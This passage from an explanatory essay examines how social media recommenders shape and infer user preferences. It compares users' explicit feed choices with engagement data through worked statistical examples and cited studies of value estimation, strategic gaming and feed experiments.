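Unlike Ana, Joan wants to change. The table doesn't include that wish, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such wishes directly. Ashton and Franklin criticize the earlier method of penalizing shifts for a similar reason. Some users welcome the way content changes their tastes, but a system that compares them with people who see random posts can't distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones.

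People have preferences about their own tastes and also about how those tastes change. Franklin and colleagues call the second kind "preference-change preferences". A man might be glad to come to love opera by going with a friend, but object if a service gave him the same taste without his noticing. Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would affect a user, it could ask her permission before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about what a film contains so they can avoid reactions they don't want.

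Asking people before every post would be unbearable, and a single post rarely changes anyone, so it seems better to ask when they choose a ranking algorithm. X could tell people about to turn on its algorithm that earlier users became more likely to follow conservative activists. The warning would be vague for any one person, since only about four more people in a hundred followed a conservative account than would have otherwise. But it would still be more informative than a label such as "For you".

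Ashton and Franklin concede that consent wouldn't end manipulation. A recommender could first change what people want to want, and then get their genuine consent to everything else. After a month of heated political posts, Ana might say that she used to be apathetic and is grateful to the feed for waking her up. Ashton and Franklin leave open how easily a system could do this.

A company could ask new users what they hope to get from the service, before its ranking has influenced them, and show them their answers a year later. This helps only partly, because families, schools and other apps have already influenced their tastes. But if having a cause made a preference suspect, nobody would have a trustworthy one, so the objection has to be to particular kinds of influence.

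Franklin and colleagues describe one such standard, under which unconscious influence interferes with people's autonomy because they can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. By that standard, Ana's follows on X are a mixed case. She knows she followed the activists because she liked their posts, but she probably doesn't know that the algorithm showed her more activists and fewer news outlets than she would otherwise have seen.

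### What people learn from posts they didn't ask for

These proposals are meant to protect people from being changed. Brown worries, conversely, that people who tightly control their feeds will miss recommendations that could help them learn what they want. On his account, being true to oneself requires understanding oneself as well as acting on desires one endorses, and people can't endorse desires they haven't recognized.

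His main example is Ellie House, a BBC journalist. Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". She began to wonder why, and came to realize that she was bisexual. If both services had shown her only what she requested, she probably wouldn't have asked for that playlist. The recommendations raised a question that she could then answer herself.

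Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model this worry mathematically. In their model, a person has fixed tastes that she doesn't know and must estimate from how much she enjoys what she consumes. More experience may not improve her estimate. If every funny post Ruth sees is also about politics, she can't tell whether she enjoys the jokes or the politics, and another hundred such posts won't help much. A few funny posts about other subjects would. The model implies that people learn their tastes more slowly when they see more of the usual combinations, and faster when those combinations are broken up.

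This counts against engagement-based ranking too if it keeps showing users the same combinations. So Brown's worry is a reason to be wary of any narrow feed, whether a company's algorithm or the user's own instructions made it narrow. It also complicates the idea that the earliest choice is the most trustworthy. In Della Lena and colleagues' model, someone who hasn't tried much may be wrong about her own tastes even if no platform has influenced her.

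Unexpected recommendations can also mislead. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to see less of her relatives. But the system is showing her the posts because of the London neighborhood she lives in, so the part of herself she has tried to overcome may not exist.

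Brown therefore wants controls that still compare a user with other people and tell her about the comparison. A request for ten random cooking articles a day involves no comparison, so it teaches her nothing about herself. A service could instead point out that she often engages with posts popular with a certain group, and ask whether she wants more of them. It would also have to explain what it means by users "like" her, because behaving similarly and sharing a postcode have very different implications. Brown admits that engineers can't yet explain the most complex recommenders this way.

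Such a question could plant an idea as well as reveal one. In the study where a chatbot interviewed people about their ideal feed, many participants repeated its suggestions. A user may likewise accept a description of herself because the service sounds sure of it. She would depend less on its word if she could change the algorithm and see what happened. Farah, for instance, could tell the service to ignore her location for a week. If the conservative posts disappeared, she would have good reason to think the service had shown them because of her neighborhood.

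## Comparing and combining feed choices with engagement data

Farah may tell the service once to ignore her location, and in the same week the company may record thousands of posts that she viewed, skipped or liked. Both kinds of evidence can mislead the company about what she would want on reflection, but usually in different ways.

| | Engagement | Feed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic error | Impulse, and the position of a post on the screen | Ambition, misleading descriptions and defaults |
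| Random error | Large for one record, small for the average of many | Large, because there are so few choices to average |
| Quantity | Often thousands of records a week | Perhaps one or two a year, and none from most people |
| Who can game it | People who write posts | People who build feeds or design the menu |

### One choice against a thousand records

Systematic error, or bias, pushes every observation in the same direction, as when shouting clips regularly hold people for longer than they would like. Random error, such as an interruption, differs from one observation to the next. If a company averages n independent observations with the same bias and variance, its expected squared error is:

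Mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Collecting more observations shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged.

Suppose a company wants to know, on a scale from 0 to 20, how much Ruth would value a science feed on reflection. It treats each engagement record and each feed choice as a reading on that scale. The numbers are invented.

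| Evidence | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 engagement records | 2 | 5 | 4 + 0.025 = 4.025 |
| One feed choice | 0.3 | 2 | 0.09 + 4 = 4.09 |
| Two independent feed choices | 0.3 | 2 | 0.09 + 2 = 2.09 |

One feed choice is almost as informative as a thousand engagement records, and two choices are much more informative than those records. Increasing the records to a million would reduce their error by only 0.025. But this comparison depends on the invented biases. If engagement had a bias of 1 instead of 2, the thousand records would have an error of 1.025, which is lower than the error of two choices.

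The company can also combine the two by taking a simple average of one choice and the engagement estimate. If the random errors are independent, this average has an error of 2.33 when both biases run in the same direction and 1.73 when they run in opposite directions. The biases could run in opposite directions if impulse makes Ruth's viewing understate the value of science to her while ambition makes her choice overstate it.

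### A year without touching the setting

Suppose Ruth picks the science feed in January and still has it in December. The formula requires independent observations, and her 365 days with the feed aren't independent. If she misread the feed's description in January, the same mistake affects every later day. With a correlation of 0.95 between the random errors on any two days, the error for the whole year would be about 3.89, hardly better than the 4.09 for a single choice. A company that counted the year as 365 independent choices would calculate an error of about 0.10.

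Ruth may also have made no decision after January. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document in which 0.72 percent of people turned on a setting to hide the number of likes on posts, while 35 percent left it on when it was on by default. If leaving a setting alone expressed a preference as clearly as changing it, the two figures should have been similar.

The company learns more from a second choice if Ruth makes it from scratch. The service could show her the alternatives again after six months and ask her to pick, without marking her current feed as the default. Her two answers could still share a bias, since she might be trying to look serious both times.

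### What a feed choice leaves undecided

When Ruth chooses a feed, she is choosing between whole ranking algorithms, whereas her engagement data is used to compare individual posts. Ten posts can appear in 3,628,800 different orders. Even if she chose among all the custom feeds on Bluesky, her choice couldn't distinguish between all those orders. The feed she picks has to use other information to rank its posts.

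A feed that a user has chosen often still ranks posts by predicted engagement. A science feed, for example, might put "Scientists are terrified by this telescope image" above a careful explanation of the same image because more people click on it. Choosing the science feed keeps out clips of people shouting, but clicks still determine which science posts the user sees first.

This division of labor can work well. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that following engagement does little harm when no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable. If Ruth's choice removes the most tempting posts, engagement becomes a safer guide to the rest. Choosing a topic doesn't guarantee that those posts are removed, because some science videos are as hard to stop watching as quarrels are.

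The company also has to decide how much weight to give each kind of engagement within the feed. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) model this decision in *Choosing the Right Weights*. They call an action "value-faithful" if people are much more likely to take it on an item they would value on reflection than on one they wouldn't. In their model, the best weight for the user is proportional to the action's value-faithfulness divided by the variance, or noise, in the company's predictions of that action.

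Suppose likes have a faithfulness of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and answers to a survey question have a faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 4. Likes should then get a weight of 0.5 and survey answers a weight of 0.2, even though the survey answers are more faithful. Predicted feed choices may also need a low weight, even if the choices themselves are trustworthy, because few people choose a feed and a model that predicts their choices has little training data.

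Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the rule on data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They assumed that a "love" reaction meant someone valued a link, and measured the faithfulness of other reactions by their correlation with it. Weights that also accounted for noise produced more value, by this measure, than either weights based on faithfulness alone or Facebook's actual weights, which had counted every emoji reaction as five ordinary likes.

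That measure of value depends on the assumption about "love" reactions. But the same weights also selected less misinformation and higher-quality websites, as judged by fact-checkers and experts, even though the researchers hadn't optimized for either.

### Using a rare action to interpret common ones

A company can also use choices to correct its engagement data. Suppose it compares the two across many users and finds that engagement estimates are 1.7 points too high relative to choices. Subtracting 1.7 from Ruth's engagement estimate leaves a bias of 0.3 and an error of 0.115. If the gap varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1, her error would be about 1.1, still lower than in any of the earlier combinations.

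This correction assumes that people who choose feeds resemble those who don't. According to Cunningham and colleagues, only a few percent of users on most platforms use any ranking control other than following accounts. Between 1 and 10 percent of Twitter's users had opted out of its algorithmic feed. If people who choose feeds are unusually troubled by their own impulses, the correction will be too large for everyone else.

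In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) developed a more elaborate method at Twitter to estimate the probability that a user valued a recommended tweet, given everything she did with it. Value can't be observed directly, so they relied on an "anchor", a rare action whose meaning they thought they knew. Their anchor was pressing "See less often" on a notification about a tweet, which they assumed nobody does to a notification they value.

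The following example simplifies their method to a few actions and uses invented numbers.

1. The company has sent some notifications at random and others that its algorithm selected. It assumes that users value none of the random ones and half of the selected ones. Users open 10 percent of the random notifications, so it infers that they open 10 percent of those they don't value.
2. Users open 20 percent of the selected notifications. They must therefore open 30 percent of those they value, because the average of 30 and 10 is 20. Out of 100,000 selected notifications, that means 15,000 opened ones that users value and 5,000 opened ones that they don't.
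3. Users press "See less often" on 1,000 of these opened notifications. By assumption, all 1,000 are among the 5,000 that users don't value, so people press the button on 20 percent of opened notifications they don't value.
4. Users reply to 4,000 of the opened notifications and press "See less often" on 100 of those. If the 20 percent rate applies here too, these 100 presses imply 500 notifications that users replied to but didn't value. They valued the other 3,500, so the probability of value given a reply is 87.5 percent.
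5. Users watch a video in 6,000 of the opened notifications and press the button on 300 of those. This implies 1,500 that they didn't value, which gives a probability of 75 percent.

In this example, replying is better evidence of value than watching a video, and the company has learned this without asking anyone what they valued.

Milli, Belli and Hardt applied the full method to three days of data from millions of Twitter users. The estimated probability of value was 65 percent after a click on the notification, 77 percent after watching a video, 84 percent after following a link and 93 percent after a reply. These estimates depended heavily on modeling the relationships between actions correctly. For example, people are more likely to press "See less often" once they have opened a notification, because they then know what it contains. When the model ignored this, the estimate after a click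 was only 32 percent, below the 50 percent it assumes before seeing any behavior.

The high figure for replies is a reason for caution, because Epstein and colleagues found that replies on X were a poor guide to people's values. The two results needn't conflict, since notifications differ from feeds. But a person who is hooked on infuriating posts may never press "See less often", and the method would then treat her angry engagement as a sign that she values those posts.

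The anchor therefore needs testing too. Milli, Belli and Hardt reject Twitter's "Favorite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark tweets or end conversations. They checked whether their estimates followed a sensible order, and recommend also checking them against surveys and user complaints. Facebook has had some success with a simpler use of rare negative feedback. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook trained its ranking on how people used the small X that hides a post, survey ratings of whether posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3 percent and views of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

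### Could a feed choice be the anchor?

Choosing a feed meets the method's requirements for an anchor less well than "See less often" does, even though the choice is rare and often deliberate.

| What the method needs | "See less often" | Switching to a feed |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows how likely it is that a user values what she acted on | Close to zero, by assumption | Unclear, since people also switch out of curiosity or to impress others |
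| Value affects the action, whatever else the user has done | Plausible for people who see the button | Fails for people who never open the menu |
| The action doesn't affect the other behavior | Plausible, since it usually comes last | Fails, because a switch changes the posts she sees afterward |
| The action means the same thing whatever led to it | Plausible if people press it only when sure | Doubtful, since a switch after a month's trial means more than a switch after ten minutes |

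Ruth's switch also differs in scale from "See less often", which applies to a single notification. The switch covers thousands of posts, some of which she may dislike, so it can't show which ones she valued.

Removing a feed after several weeks of use would be a better anchor. The company could ask how likely it is that Ruth valued a week on the feed, and relate that to her session lengths, return visits and replies during the same week. Because the removal comes afterward, it can't have caused that behavior. Someone who has used a feed for a month also knows what she is removing.

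Even this anchor would miss many cases, because people often abandon a feed without removing it. Some also remove a feed they valued because the project they used it for has ended. A company might do better to use removals to check its model. If the model estimates that the clips feed is worth little to certain users, those users should remove it more often than others do. If they don't, the model is probably wrong about them, or they can't find the button to remove the feed.

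### What the timing of return visits reveals

Few people remove feeds, but nearly everyone who uses an app leaves it and comes back. The "System-2 recommender" of Agarwal and colleagues, which estimates utility from the timing of these returns, represents the rate at which a user visits as:

Rate = μ + sum over past visits of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

Here μ is her basic rate of visiting and s is the time since a past visit. That visit directly triggers an average of a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ because it was useful. b₁ and b₂ determine how quickly each effect fades. The method assumes that impulse fades faster, so b₁ is larger than b₂.

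Agarwal and colleagues used b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1 in their simulations. Suppose time is measured in days, a session of clips has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a science session has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. The table shows how much each session adds to Ruth's rate of visiting, in visits per day.

| Time since the session | After clips | After science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
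| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session directly leads to half a further visit on average, so a company that only counted visits couldn't tell the clips from the science. It could tell them apart by timing, because the clips bring Ruth back within hours and the science brings her back the next day. The system adjusts its estimates of what tempts her and what she finds useful until they best explain when she returned and what she had seen. It then ranks posts by estimated usefulness alone.

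In simulations, this ranking achieved the highest possible utility. Ranking by impulse and usefulness together, a stand-in for ranking by engagement, did much worse when the two conflicted. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes. When Agarwal and colleagues made impulse fade as slowly as usefulness, the method could no longer tell the two apart.

The method also needs a lot of data. One simulation used 1,024 batches of 1,000 visits for a single user, which would take someone who opens an app ten times a day about 280 years to produce. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling people whose behavior is very similar, but this would make the estimates less personal. The proof behind the method requires that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she has visited before, whereas real recommenders keep learning from each visit.

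Return visits might become more informative if people had several feeds. When Ruth opens the app the next morning and goes straight to her science feed, she chooses an algorithm before any post has tempted her. She makes this kind of choice much more often than she changes her settings. The app would have to open on a neutral page, because otherwise people would land in the first feed without choosing it.

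### Deciding when to ask

A company can also use engagement data to decide when to interrupt a user with a question. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz explain in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) that a recommender can estimate how much an answer would improve its recommendations and compare this with the burden on the user.

Suppose Ruth would lose 4 points of value from the wrong feed and 0.5 from being asked which feed she prefers. If the company is 95 percent sure that she prefers science, asking prevents an average loss of only 0.2 points, so it isn't worthwhile. If the company is 60 percent sure, asking prevents an average loss of 1.6 points. These figures assume that her answer is always right and that the company is as confident as it should be. A company that trusts biased engagement data may be 95 percent sure that she prefers clips, and never ask. It should therefore also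 ask a small random sample of users, however confident it is.

### When feeds compete to be chosen

Any signal that brings rewards gives people a reason to manipulate it. Milli, Pierson and Garg cite leaked Facebook documents in which European political parties complained that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative. If a service instead promoted the feeds picked by the most people, feed creators would gain from whatever made people pick their feeds.

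A feed's name alone might affect whether people choose it. "Deep Focus" sounds better than "Videos sorted by predicted viewing time", though both could describe the same feed. The label "non-personalized" on MovieLens may have made that option less appealing. A description that flatters the user could also influence the choice. If a menu recommends a feed "for curious minds", people like Mina may choose it for what it implies about them, and Ruth may keep it after it is no longer useful to her.

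The company has more scope to influence the result through its choice of which feeds to offer. Suppose Ruth would value the default feed at 3, an unfiltered chronological feed at 2 and a calm personalized feed at 6. If the menu contains only the first two, she will pick the default, and the company can then announce that users prefer its algorithm. Her choice is sincere and well informed, but it shows only that she prefers the default to the chronological feed, not which feed she would have valued most.

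Boutilier and colleagues expect strategic behavior more from content creators than from users, who have less to gain from it. People who build feeds are in a similar position to creators. Some users still manipulate controls. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that people on Twitter reported or hid posts to help a cause, and some platforms now limit how much such actions count.

In the model that Milli, Pierson and Garg use, manipulation by creators wastes effort but doesn't hurt the user. Two creators compete for her attention and put equal effort into manipulation, so the better item wins as often as it would without manipulation. Similarly, if two independent feeds both had clever names, the effects of the names might cancel out. But that wouldn't protect Ruth from a company that writes the menu, because no rival can match that advantage.

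A service could reduce these problems by letting people try feeds under neutral names, in random order, before it tells them who made each one. It could also reward feeds that people still endorse after a month, rather than rewarding feeds for being picked. Feed builders would then have to satisfy people who know the feed well. Builders might still influence these later endorsements, for instance by praising readers every week for being thoughtful.

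### A test with a later verdict

Feed choices and engagement would be easier to compare if researchers knew what people later endorsed. Several thousand people could use two neutrally named feeds for two weeks each, in random order, while researchers recorded their engagement. Participants would then choose one feed to use for the following month.

The researchers shouldn't give everyone the feed they chose, because people tend to defend their own decisions and may also find control satisfying in itself. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, participants' satisfaction with a news feed seemed closely tied to how much control they felt they had. The researchers could instead use a lottery that gives participants a three-in-four chance of getting the feed they pick, so that the choice matters but some people get the other feed.

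At the end of the month, the researchers would ask participants whether they were glad of the time they had spent and whether they were happy to have the tastes the feed served. Only the second question concerns second-order preferences. People who had stopped using the feed would need to answer too.

The researchers could then test how well engagement, choices, and both together predict these answers for participants whose data they hadn't used to build the predictions. They should also compare these with a short questionnaire from the start of the study, since it might predict the answers as well as a choice does. The results should distinguish people who would have opened a menu on their own from those who chose only because the study asked them to.

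In this design, a month on a feed may itself change what people endorse, and better statistics can't fix that problem. Asking participants the same questions at the start would show how far their standards had moved, but not whether their earlier or later answers should count.

Researchers have recently run parts of this test. Popowski and colleagues had people compare whole feeds and rate the posts in them, but only within a single session. Barua and colleagues recorded what people watched alongside their written preferences. With the tool that asked questions during viewing, videos matching people's wishes made up 49.3 percent of the feed but 58.7 percent of viewing time. With the other tool, the two shares were almost equal. Each group had seven or eight people, so that difference could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't ask participants weeks later what they endorsed.

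*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports the experiment closest in scale. Around the 2024 American presidential election, Stray, Baker and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to the usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. For six months, a browser extension altered participants' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit and recorded 84 million acts of engagement. Participants also answered up to three surveys.

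Across the five alternatives, daily use rose by 0.32 minutes on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. Users reported slightly worse experiences, while hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly. A company that looked only at time spent on X would have counted the change as an improvement. But the survey result combines all three platforms, so it doesn't show that the people who spent longer on X had worse experiences.

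Participants in that experiment didn't know which ranking they had and couldn't choose another. A similar extension could offer a menu of rankings halfway through. Keeping people until the end would be harder. The first survey drew 16,823 responses, including some from people who later dropped out, and the last drew 3,739. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups, but a test of endorsement would be more vulnerable to dropout bias, because people who regret their feed may be the quickest to uninstall the extension.
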